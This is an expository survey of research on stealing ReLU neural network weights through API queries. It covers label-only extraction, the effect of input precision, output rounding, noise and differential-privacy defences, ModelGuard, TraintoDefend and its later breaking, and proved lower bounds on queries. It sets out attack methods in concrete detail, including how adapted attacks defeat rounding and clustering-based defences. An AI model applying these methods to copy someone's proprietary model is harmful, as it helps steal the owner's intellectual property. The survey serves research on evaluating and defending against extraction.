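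The test network had 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden units in four layers, and classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 with 52% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision, and all the signs correctly. This was not a complete attack from labels alone, because they computed the slopes of the boundary from the network's own weights, left out the time needed to sort the folds by unit, which they estimated would take weeks, and assumed a perfect copy of all the layers before the one under attack. A few thousand folds were enough for the first layer, but later layers could require millions.

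They later added a complete attack that uses only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* points out that this network was never trained. Its designers chose the weights and adjusted the biases so that each unit is on for about half of the sampled inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

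### Units that almost never switch

A polynomial number of queries is enough only if every unit produces folds reasonably often. Ito and colleagues tested this assumption in a paper presented at the Crypto 2026 conference. They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 units on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In each layer, they found the unit that was least often on and the unit that was least often off on random inputs. Both frequencies fell exponentially with depth.

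If a unit is on with probability p, the chance that it differs between two random inputs is 2p(1 − p), and in the experiment the number of folds was roughly proportional to this chance. A unit that is on for one input in a million therefore produces about 1/250,000 as many folds as one that is on half the time. In deep layers, finding folds for the units with p closest to 0 or 1 can take exponentially many queries.

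Missing a unit that is always off does not harm the attack, but missing even one that is always on can spoil the recovery of the next layer. Ito and colleagues left out one always-on unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error in the recovered weights shrank at first as they added folds, then levelled off. If a unit never switches, no number of queries will reveal its activation boundary.

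They then found a way round the problem. A ReLU that is always on passes on its input unchanged. If the two-unit network accepts only values of x between 2 and 5, u is always x − 1 and the output is 2x + v − 6. The attacker can't find the line x = 1 but doesn't need it. In a deep network, the weights of an always-on unit merge with those of the next layer in the same way, and the attacker can recover the combination from folds that belong to the next layer. The copy then has no ReLU at that unit. If a layer has several such units, the attacker recovers only a mixture of their weights, which is enough to reproduce the outputs.

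The copy is correct as long as these units stay in their usual states. If n units are off with a probability of at most ε, and m units are on with a probability of at most ε, this holds for a random input with a probability of at least

1 − (n + m)ε.

With 20 such units and an ε of one in a million, the figure is 99.998%. The guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution that defines ε, because other inputs might switch these units much more often.

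An owner therefore gains little protection from units that almost never switch. They can make some weights exponentially hard to recover individually, but the attacker can recover those weights in combination, which captures nearly all of their effect on the network's behaviour. Ito and colleagues tested the new step on networks with 1, 2 and 13 always-on units in the fourth layer, and it worked in all three. They describe both their attack and the 2025 one as entirely theoretical, because both assume the attacker can locate folds without error.

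### Complete attacks on small networks

Two later papers from 2026 made label-only attacks more practical. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sped up the sorting of folds by unit. The 2025 attack does a heavy calculation for each pair of folds it compares. The new method does most of the heavy work once per fold, then compares two folds with a simple multiplication. For 2,000 folds, this reduced the sorting time from an estimated 847 hours to about one minute, but it did not reduce the number of queries.

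*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, by Ito, Miura and Todo, removed the need for separate queries to find signs. When a unit switches on, it adds a multiple of its own weights to the direction of the decision boundary. The attacker can look for this contribution in the folds already collected. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, 50 folds per unit gave the correct sign for 506 of the 510 units tested. The 2025 method got 337 right from the same folds, even with access to the network's internals.

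The same paper reports what it calls the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The networks had 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 units.

| Source | Target | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | First of four hidden layers of 64 units | 21 million | All weights, without signs |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Second layer of the same network | 1.8 billion | All weights, without signs |
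| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Third layer of the same network | 4.9 billion | 26 of 64 units, without signs |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 2.1 billion | Largest error 2⁻³⁶ |
| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | Four hidden layers of 16 units | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% (digits) and 100% (clothing) of test inputs |
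| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* | Six hidden layers of 16 units | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% (digits) and 99.7% (clothing) of test inputs |

Hiding the scores does increase the number of queries extraction needs. An attack on the raw outputs of LeNet-5 had recovered the same two layers with about 164 million queries, and the label-only attack needed about 13 times as many. Deeper networks also require more queries. Adding two hidden layers of 16 units multiplied the total number of queries by 20, mainly because the researchers collected 400,000 folds instead of 20,000.

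The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the 100,000 test inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothing. The attack also ignored units that were on for at most 1% of such inputs. Some of these units may be on more often for real pictures, in which case the copy would make more mistakes on the inputs customers send.

### Each extra bit of precision costs one query

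An attacker can approximate a point on the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In the two-unit network, the label along the line y = 0 is "no" at x = 0 and "yes" at x = 3, and the boundary is at x = 2.5. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains the boundary. After 10 queries, the attacker knows its position to within 0.003, and after 20 queries to within 0.000003. Carlini and colleagues note that this search can never give the exact location, but the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Going from 25 bits of precision to 50 takes 25 more queries per point.

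The number of input dimensions affects the number of queries much more than the precision of each search does. To describe a fold, the attacker must measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of it, which takes about one search per input dimension on each side. With 784 input dimensions and 50 queries per search, that is about 78,000 queries. The totals in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* work out to about 265,000 queries per fold, including those needed to find it. An owner who makes the boundary 1,000 times harder to locate adds only about ten queries to each search, as long as the attacker can still narrow the search by repeated halving.

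Halving the search interval locates a boundary point more precisely until the computer can no longer distinguish the two halves. Near 1, the gap between neighbouring values is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic, 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. A search that starts from an interval of length 3 reaches these gaps after about 54, 25 and 12 queries respectively.

Precision matters because the attack needs the direction of the boundary as well as its position. If the attacker locates two points a distance L apart, each with an error of e, the slope between them can be wrong by about 2e/L. The two points must lie on the same flat piece of the boundary, and these pieces can be small in a deep network. For a piece 0.01 wide, the error in the slope is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 64-bit precision and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 32-bit. At 16-bit it is about 0.2, which is too large for the slope to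 be useful. These are best cases, since rounding inside the network adds error.

An attacker can use more bits for their own calculations. Carlini and colleagues point out that multiplying the number of bits by k reduces rounding errors exponentially, while arithmetic takes only k² times as long. But the attacker can't change the precision of the owner's computers. The low-precision tests in *Beyond Scalar Probes* used numerical outputs. For label-only attacks, Ito and colleagues say that reliable extraction under realistic noise is still an open problem.

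### An API that accepts only 8-bit images

In an 8-bit image, each colour value of a pixel is one of 256 levels. If the service scales these levels from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart. An attacker who changes a single value can therefore locate the decision boundary only to within 0.004, however precisely the network computes, and reaches that limit after eight queries. The label-only attacks of 2024 and 2025, and those of Ito, Miura and Todo, all assume that the attacker can submit arbitrary real numbers. An API that accepts only 8-bit images breaks this assumption, so the attacks would probably fail there as published.

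This does not prove security. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, and the label of every possible image gives some information about the weights. Nobody has shown that these labels are too few or too coarse to determine a good copy.

Coarse inputs also make the attacker's task easier, because a copy has to be right only on inputs the API accepts. Suppose the two-unit network accepts only whole numbers. Then 2u + v is always a whole number, and the label is "yes" when it is 5 or more. Replacing the constant −4 with −4.3 or −4.9 leaves every label the same. The attacker can no longer determine the constant, even with unlimited queries, but any of these values gives a perfect copy for label-only use. Limiting input precision can therefore protect the exact weights without protecting the behaviour that customers pay for.

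### What "exact" means for each goal

Recovered weights can be "exact" only to a stated number of bits, and only up to changes that leave every label the same. Recovering them this exactly requires accurate directions at the folds, so it is the goal most sensitive to the precision of inputs and arithmetic.

Whether functional equivalence requires exact decision-boundary information depends on which outputs have to match. Labels do not reveal the scale of the logits, so an attacker who has only labels can build a copy that gets every label right but has the wrong confidence scores. For the photograph in the first section, doubling the logits would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.88 without changing the label.

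A copy can have high fidelity, or agreement with the original on a chosen set of inputs, without an exact boundary. Its labels differ only for inputs between its own boundary and the original's. If we change the constant in the two-unit network from −4 to −4.001 and spread the inputs evenly between 0 and 10, the labels differ on one input in 40,000. High agreement is also weak evidence that the weights are right. In experiments where the attacker had some access to the network's internals, Biswas and colleagues made copies of two small artificial networks that agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. When they withheld the true weights from the step that finds the signs, that step made more mistakes, but the final agreement stayed high.

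An attacker who only wants an accurate model doesn't need to locate the decision boundary, because distillation can use the labels of ordinary inputs, most of which are far from any boundary.

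## Do output rounding and other defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

Returning only a label is the extreme case of rounding, and researchers have extracted small networks even from labels. Owners who want to keep selling scores can instead round them, add random noise, or train the network so that exact scores reveal less. Each of these defences has stopped or weakened at least one published attack, but most did much worse against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

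### What rounding removes and what it leaves

Suppose the owner of the two-unit network rounds every output to the nearest 0.1. At (2, 2) the output is 1. Raising x by 0.001 raises the output to 1.002, but the API still returns 1.0. The attacks on exact scores compare outputs at inputs that are very close together, so against this API they would nearly always measure a slope of zero.

An attacker can still measure the slope over longer distances. As x increases, the rounded output jumps from 1.0 to 1.1 at x = 2.025, to 1.2 at x = 2.075 and to 1.3 at x = 2.125. Each jump raises the output by 0.1 and the jumps are 0.05 apart, so the slope is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. Rounding hides differences smaller than a step, but the exact output still determines where the jumps occur.

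Rounding shifts each answer by at most half a step, so if the step is s, two answers at inputs a distance L apart give the slope to within s/L. In the example, the error can reach 100 at a distance of 0.001 but cannot exceed 0.1 at a distance of 1. This bound holds only if both inputs lie in the same linear region. The example's region where both units are on has no upper limit, so the attacker can space the inputs as far apart as needed. In a large network, the regions can be so small that the output passes through only a few rounding steps, or none, before the slope changes.

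The first tests of rounding used models without this limitation. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of softmax models whose logits follow one linear formula over the whole input space. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

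They also tested decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions into final groups called leaves. Their attack used confidence scores to tell leaves apart, so rounding could make two leaves look the same. For most of the trees that predict a class, rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack. For two trees, rounding had no effect until only two places were left. Rounding the confidence scores did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because each leaf's prediction was already unique.

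### A test on small ReLU networks

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (2026), by MIT students Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests rounding against Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack on ReLU networks. The students kept the network's weights and internal arithmetic at full precision and rounded only the final output. In their notation, keeping N bits means rounding to the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N).

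They ran the original attack on nine networks, three random seeds for each of three architectures. It succeeded on eight with exact outputs but on none with outputs rounded to 32 bits. The rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion on average. No customer would notice the change, so the defence appeared to have no drawback.

Rounding the weights was much less effective. The original attack still worked almost perfectly on networks with 16-bit weights and stopped working only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still an ordinary ReLU network, and its exact outputs let an attacker measure exact slopes.

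Noman and colleagues then wrote an adapted attack that measures slopes over long rather than very short distances within a linear region. They tested it on six networks with one hidden layer. Three had 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, and the other three had 40 inputs and 20 hidden units.

| Bits kept | Rounding step | Average relative change in output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
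| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Not reported | Not run | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Not reported | Not run | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.125 | A few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

According to the abstract, the adapted attack recovered every network at 18 bits or more, but one of the six runs at 18 bits failed. The standard for success is also much lower than it was in 2020, because Noman and colleagues count a copy as useful if its average error is less than half the average size of the output. Their best copies had a relative error of about 10⁻⁴ at 32 bits, and the errors were still below 10% at 20 bits. Rounding therefore made the copies much less precise, even in the runs listed as successes in the table.

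It also made the attack require far more queries. On the largest network in the study, with 80 inputs, 40 units and about 3,300 parameters, the adapted attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits. That is over 2,000 queries per parameter, compared with 30 for the much larger network of 2020. At 18 bits the attack used 12.2 million queries and produced a copy with an error of 35%. At 16 bits it used 31.5 million, and the error was 68%.

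Noman and colleagues attribute the failure at 16 bits to the size of the linear regions. A measurement has to span many rounding steps within a single region, and the regions in these networks were usually too small for that. More queries could not help, because the attack rejected most measurements and the rest were too noisy to reveal individual units.

### Why failure at 16 bits is not a lower bound

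These networks are tiny, and Noman and colleagues trained them only on random data. The main results come from three seeds per architecture, and those for the largest network come from only one. The threshold near 16 bits depends on the size of these networks' linear regions, so it could be higher or lower for another network.

One result in the study does not fit the threshold. In a preliminary run on a network with two hidden layers of 15 units, the adapted attack produced a copy with an error of 11% to 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, and failed only at 4 bits. This contradicts Noman and colleagues' description of rounding to 8 bits as safe, although a single run is weak evidence about deeper networks in general.

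An attacker who receives rounded scores can also switch to a label-only attack, so coarse rounding cannot prevent extraction of the small networks on which those attacks work. It may still make extraction much harder, and it affects customers relatively little. Even at 8 bits, the output changes by about 0.1% on average, which many applications could tolerate.

### Random noise and the cost of averaging

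A server can also round at random. If the true output is 1.03 and the step is 0.1, it would return 1.0 with 70% probability and 1.1 with 30% probability. Ordinary rounding returns 1.0 however often someone repeats the query, but the random answers average 1.03. An attacker who can repeat queries can therefore recover information that ordinary rounding removes.

The same is true of any independent noise with an average of zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of r answers has a standard deviation of

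σ/√r.

Making the recovered output ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many queries, and each extra bit of accuracy takes four times as many. The search for a decision boundary needs only one more query for each extra bit. With σ = 0.01, recovering a single output to within about 10⁻⁸ would take a trillion repetitions. Noise can therefore greatly increase the number of queries needed for very precise answers, but nobody has shown that an attacker needs that much precision. The noise also affects every score customers receive, and those who want to remove it have to pay for repeated queries.

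Differential privacy gives such noise a mathematical guarantee. It requires that changing one secret item, usually one person's record, changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means stronger protection. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that protecting the training data in this way does not protect the model. A training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero protects the data perfectly, but an attacker can easily recover the weights. They suggested applying the definition to the weights but left open how to do it.

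Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, applied the idea to the decision boundary. Their defence, boundary differential privacy, leaves most labels alone and randomises only those for inputs within a chosen distance of the boundary. For any two such inputs, an attacker who has the two randomised labels should learn almost nothing about whether the true labels agree:

e^−ε ≤ Pr[true labels agree] / Pr[true labels differ] ≤ e^ε,

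where both probabilities take the two answers into account. To achieve this for a classifier with two classes, the server returns the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε).

For ε = 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, p is about 53.5%, so a label near the boundary is little better than a random guess.

Zheng and colleagues' definition covers only two answers at a time, although they say that the attacker cannot find the boundary more precisely than the chosen distance "no matter how many queries" the API answers. If the server drew fresh noise for every repetition, the majority of 1,000 answers to the same query would be right nearly 99% of the time. To prevent this, their server stores each answer and returns it again when the same input arrives. But the server reuses an answer only for an identical input, so two photographs that differ slightly in one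 pixel get separate random answers, although their true labels nearly always agree.

In the first experiments, differentially private perturbation reduced the agreement between copy and original by up to 12 percentage points for inputs near the decision boundary. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a later version of the work by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extends the defence to more than two classes and tests it on image classifiers, where it reduced agreement by only 1.5 to 4 points.

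The defence made the service considerably worse for customers. In most tests on tables of data, the server returned the true label for more than 80% of queries, so it could have changed almost one in five. For the image classifiers, it returned the true label for more than 90%. The server also has to check whether each input is near the boundary, which can take two extra runs of the model per input feature. For an image of 784 pixels, that is over 1,500 extra runs, although the server can stop as soon as it finds a neighbouring point with a different label.

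Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, showed how averaging undermines any defence that keeps drawing noise from the same distribution. They report that boundary differential privacy failed against an adapted version of their attack, and a survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), describes the defence as broken. Yan and colleagues propose estimating how much each user, or group of users working together, has learned about the model, and adding more noise as that estimate rises. Customers whose queries look informative would then get worse answers.

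A more recent design removes the benefit of repeating queries by fixing the random choice in advance for many inputs. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) considers services that predict costs and return the best decision, such as the cheapest route. When an input lies close to the boundary between several candidate decisions, the server picks one at random and returns it for every input with the same candidates. Small changes to the input therefore reveal nothing new as long as the candidates stay the same. Some customers get a slightly worse decision than the best one, but the paper proves a limit on the loss.

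### ModelGuard

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the server alters its answers, has plenty of computing power and can repeat any query without limit. Such an attacker can reduce random noise to its average by repeating queries, so the paper considers only deterministic changes. The server must keep the most likely class the same, and the changes to the probabilities must add up to no more than a fixed limit. For the photograph of a cat in the first section, the server might return 0.55, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10 instead of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, a total change of 0.62 out of a possible 2.

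The stronger of their two designs, ModelGuard-S, groups similar answers and returns one representative for the whole group. An attacker who receives the representative cannot tell which member of the group was the true answer. Tang and colleagues proved that, for N queries to a model with C classes, any method of reconstructing the true answers has

expected squared error ≥ (NC/2πe) × exp(2h/NC).

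Here h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker remains about the true answers after seeing the altered ones. Larger groups leave more uncertainty and so force a larger error.

The groups also have to stay consistent over time. In one experiment, the server formed new groups as queries arrived and always returned the nearest representative. When the attacker sent the same 50,000 photographs a second time, 2,335 of one model's answers changed. The attacker could tell from the changes which true answers lay near the edge of a group. Averaging the two rounds reduced the mean error on those answers from 0.300 to 0.193. ModelGuard-S avoids this leak by always using the oldest group that fits.

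Tang and colleagues compared several defences on four image classifiers. The table shows the results for one that sorts photographs into 256 categories with 85.7% accuracy. The simplest attacker trains a copy directly on the altered answers, while informed attackers first try to undo the changes. MAD, an earlier defence, alters the probabilities to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. ModelGuard-W, Tang and colleagues' own weaker design, assumes that the attacker will barely try to undo the changes.

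| Defence | Accuracy of copy, simplest attack | Accuracy of copy, strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 80.8% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Label only | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% |

ModelGuard-W was by far the best defence against the simplest attack, but it was almost useless against an informed attacker, as was MAD. ModelGuard-S and label-only answers remained almost as effective, because the attacker cannot undo a change that turns many different true answers into the same output. Rounding to one decimal place also merges answers, but it left too many distinct ones to hide much.

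Even the best result for a defender in the table leaves the attacker with a copy that is right three times out of four. On a classifier with only ten categories, the strongest attacks produced copies that were 85% to 88% accurate under every defence, because the labels alone were almost enough to train a good copy.

ModelGuard-S makes the confidence scores somewhat less useful to customers. Tang and colleagues tested a common use of the scores, spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores still worked well, at 0.8 or above, as long as the total change to them was at most 0.75, but the comparison in the table allowed a change of up to 1. Label-only answers always scored 0.5 because they contain no confidence values. ModelGuard-S added almost nothing to the response time.

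The entropy formula limits how well an attacker can reconstruct the true answers, but it does not yield a safe number of queries, because a poor reconstruction can still be enough to train a useful copy. The value of h must also reflect everything the attacker knows, including that a single set of weights produced all the answers. Once the answers contain more numbers than the network has weights, the true answers can no longer vary independently, so their joint entropy falls to minus infinity and the guaranteed error falls to zero. The experiments tested only copying by training, so they do not show how ModelGuard would affect an attack that recovers weights from slopes.

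### TraintoDefend

The defences above alter the answers. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed changing the weights instead, in what they called the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction. Earlier attacks had struggled to separate units with similar weights, so their method, TraintoDefend, makes units similar on purpose. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

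total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared differences between the weights of paired units).

The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the units to be similar. Kurian and Aysu expected similar units to switch on and off together. The change in slope at an activation boundary would then mix the weights of several units, and the attacker could not separate them. Kurian and Aysu argued that protecting the first layer was enough, because the attacks recover layers in order and cannot continue without recovering the first.

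Without the defence, the existing attacks extracted the networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours. After the networks were retrained with the penalty, the attacks could not extract any of them within 48 hours, the time limit that Kurian and Aysu set. The accuracy of the networks trained on handwritten digits changed by less than one percentage point, and improved in three of the seven cases. The defence adds no work when the network answers a query, but the owner has to retrain the network.

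In NC State's November 2025 announcement, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Kurian says that the technique "effectively protects against these attacks". Aysu adds that people who try to get around security measures eventually find a way. The paper is more cautious and concedes that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security".

Kurian and Aysu also estimated the attack's chance of success without running it, using the probability that a random input falls between the activation boundaries of two units, where one is on and the other is off. For one network, the defence reduced that probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. But an attacker does not have to choose inputs at random. If two units switch at x = 1 and x = 1.01, hardly any random inputs fall between the boundaries, but an attacker who takes steps of 0.001 around x = 1 can cross the first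 boundary without crossing the second.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, tested whether similar units switched together in six protected networks that Kurian and Aysu had published, with between 116,000 and 302,000 measurements on each. When the steps were small enough, no measurement crossed the boundaries of two units. The slopes still revealed each unit separately, so similar units switching together did not explain the defence's success.

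The attack had failed at a later stage, when it sorted its measurements by unit. Its sorting rule treated two measurements as coming from the same unit if a few weights matched, even when the rest were quite different. This caused no errors in ordinary networks. In the protected networks with two hidden layers, the rule put all the units of the first layer into one group, whether there were 8 or 64.

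In November 2026, Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the available weights together with the constant that each unit adds. Recovery of the protected layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2^−22.27, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. They did not have to change how the attack measures slopes.

Wu and colleagues recovered only the signatures of the first layer. They did not recover the signs or the later layers, so they did not steal a complete network. But TraintoDefend protected the first layer, and Kurian and Aysu had relied on that protection to secure all the other layers. According to Wu and colleagues, TraintoDefend was the only defence against cryptanalytic extraction that researchers still believed to be effective.

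### Testing a defence as if the attacker had read about it

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an owner who uses TraintoDefend should assume that the attacker has read the paper. Kurian and Aysu tested the defence only against attacks that other researchers had written before it existed. Running those attacks for 48 hours, or even much longer, could not show what would happen if someone changed the sorting rule.

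Noman et al. and Tang et al. each designed new attacks against the defences they studied, and both found weaknesses that older attacks had missed. Surviving such a test does not prove that a defence is strong. Tang et al. lacked the computing power to run their best attack in full, so they tested an approximation instead. Defences for neural networks also lack AES's long record of withstanding attacks. TraintoDefend had been public for about a year when Wu et al. broke it.

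## What lower bounds on the number of queries have been proved?

Published attacks give only upper bounds on the number of queries needed to copy a network, so a safe query limit would have to rest on a proved lower bound. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) suggested that such bounds could inform how many queries an API should allow each user. Researchers have proved several lower bounds for ReLU networks. The simplest applies to almost any model but is low, and the high ones are for networks designed to be hard to copy.

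### Counting the possible answers

The simplest bound compares the amount of secret information with the amount each answer can carry. Suppose the owner's model is one of 2ᴴ equally likely models, so that identifying it takes H bits, and that each answer is r bits long. One query has at most 2ʳ possible answers, and q queries have at most 2^(rq) possible sequences of answers. The attacker bases its final guess on the sequence it received, so it can tell apart at most 2^(rq) models. Its chance of naming the right one is therefore at most

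2^(rq) / 2ᴴ = 2^(rq − H).

An attacker needs at least H/r queries to be sure of success. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not lower this bound, because the bound already accounts for those answers.

Take a network with 100,000 weights and, for illustration, allow 25 bits for each. H is then 2.5 million.

| Form of answer | Bits per answer | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
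| Ten 64-bit scores | 640 | 3,900 |
| One 64-bit score | 64 | 39,000 |
| One score rounded to 8 bits | 8 | 313,000 |
| One of ten labels | 3.3 | 750,000 |
| Yes or no | 1 | 2.5 million |

With 64-bit answers, an attacker who stops at exactly 39,000 queries is about 60 short of the minimum, and its chance of getting every weight right is at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. Like the limits for ciphers, this bound caps the attacker's advantage for each number of queries, and it holds even against unlimited computing power. However, it applies only to recovering every weight. The same counting argument does not rule out an attacker knowing three quarters of the weights after about 30,000 queries.

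The matrix cipher from the second section meets the bound exactly, since 16,384 key bits divided by 128 bits per answer gives the 128 queries the attacker needed. Attacks on neural networks have used far more queries than the bound requires. The 2020 attack on a network of about this size used 2^21.5 queries, roughly 76 times the minimum for 64-bit answers. Liu and colleagues used 297 million queries on a deeper network with 6,800 parameters, for which the same calculation gives a minimum of fewer than 2,700.

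Part of the gap arises because a 64-bit answer rarely provides 64 bits of new information. In the two-unit network, for example, a fourth answer from the same linear region adds nothing to three well-chosen ones. *Spore* (2026), a paper about extracting private data from language models, uses a bound that accounts for this by dividing the number of bits the attacker needs by the information each answer provides about the secret, rather than by the answer's length. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap better attacks could close.

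### How many bits are secret?

The bound is too high because the figure of 2.5 million bits wrongly assumes both that every combination of weights is equally likely and that each one is a different model.

The symmetries of ReLU networks lower the minimum number of queries only slightly. Consider a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. Rescaling removes one number per unit, or 3,200 bits at 25 bits each. The order of the units removes another 716 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to arrange 128 units. Together they lower the minimum by about 60 queries, at 64 bits per query. Each dead unit lowers it by about 300 queries, because the unit's incoming and outgoing weights have no effect on the answers.

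Training could have a far larger effect. The trained weights depend on the data, the training program and some random choices, and an attacker may know the first two. If the attacker did, and the program always produced the same weights from the same 64-bit random seed, there would be at most 2⁶⁴ possible models, and the bound would fall from 39,000 queries to one. Real training has other sources of randomness, such as irregularities in graphics chips, so H is higher in practice, but an owner cannot find it by counting weights. If some models are more likely than others, the safe choice is to set 2⁻ᴴ equal to the probability of the most likely one, given everything the attacker knows. H also falls if the attacker would accept an approximate copy, because many slightly different models then count as the same.

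The seed example also shows that the bound ignores computation. One or two answers might determine the right seed, but the attacker would have to run the training program up to 2⁶⁴ times to find it. Similarly, for AES with a 128-bit key and 128-bit answers, the bound gives a minimum of one query, although engineers use one key to protect billions of messages. AES is safe because finding the key takes too much computation.

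### Why chosen queries beat random examples

The counting bound also applies to the classifier from Vaikuntanathan's lecture, which divides a circle with a straight line through the centre. The line's angle can be anywhere between 0 and π. To know it to within ε, the attacker has to distinguish about π/ε positions, which takes log₂(π/ε) bits. Each label provides at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 12 queries for ε = 0.001.

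Repeated halving achieves this minimum, because either label rules out half of the range where the line could still be. After 100 random points, the line is typically confined to about 2% of the range. Another random point helps only if it falls there, because the attacker can already predict the label anywhere else. This is why the attacker needs roughly 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen queries.

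Some services also return a counterfactual explanation, a similar input that would have received a different label. This explanation can carry far more bits than a label because it contains a whole input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), researchers have proved upper bounds on the number of counterfactual queries an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier.

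### A function that is almost always zero

Halving depends on each answer showing which half to keep. Chen, Klivans and Meka give an example in which it doesn't. Their network has one input x and three units:

F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ).

The output is zero except between a and a + δ, where it has a small triangular bump. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the bump is 0.001 wide, it could be in any of about 1,000 separate places. A query that misses the bump returns zero and rules out only one place. The attacker may therefore need about 1,000 queries, even though about ten bits are enough to specify the position and each answer contains 64.

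A larger output weight can make the bump arbitrarily tall without making it any easier to find, so missing it can cause a large average error.

Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that output zero unless k of the inputs all lie in specific narrow ranges, which together define a box. If each input can take p values, there are p^k possible boxes, a number that grows exponentially with k, and each query that returns zero rules out at most one. Such a network needs only 3k units in its first hidden layer and one in its second.

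For 8-bit images, p is 256. With k = 16, the network has 48 units in its first layer and 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ possible boxes, as many as there are AES-128 keys. If the owner picks the box at random, an attacker who makes q queries and then guesses finds it with a probability of at most

(q + 1)/2¹²⁸.

This bound needs no unproved assumption and holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. But it rules out only perfect copies, and the network it protects has no practical use. Without making any queries, an attacker can write a copy that always returns zero, which agrees with the original on all but one in 2¹²⁸ inputs.

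*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that the number of training samples needed to guarantee high accuracy on every input grows exponentially with both the network's depth and its input dimension. The result covers every possible training algorithm, but the guarantee has to hold for every network of a given architecture, including those with hidden bumps.

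### Hardness borrowed from cryptography

A more useful bound would rule out even a mediocre copy. Cryptography provides one for networks that contain a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient attacker can distinguish from a random one. An attacker who could predict the function's value at a new random input noticeably better than by guessing could also distinguish it from a random function. Therefore, no efficient attacker can learn a pseudorandom function, whatever form the copy takes. Leslie Valiant noticed this connection between cryptography and learning in 1984.

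In learning theory, a membership query asks whether a chosen input belongs to a class, so it is equivalent to a hard-label query with two labels. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed that no polynomial-time method using these queries can predict all Boolean formulas or all constant-depth threshold circuits, provided that at least one of three problems is hard: inverting RSA encryption, factoring certain large numbers, or recognising squares in modular arithmetic. Their proof starts from an encryption system that stays secure even when an attacker can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted.

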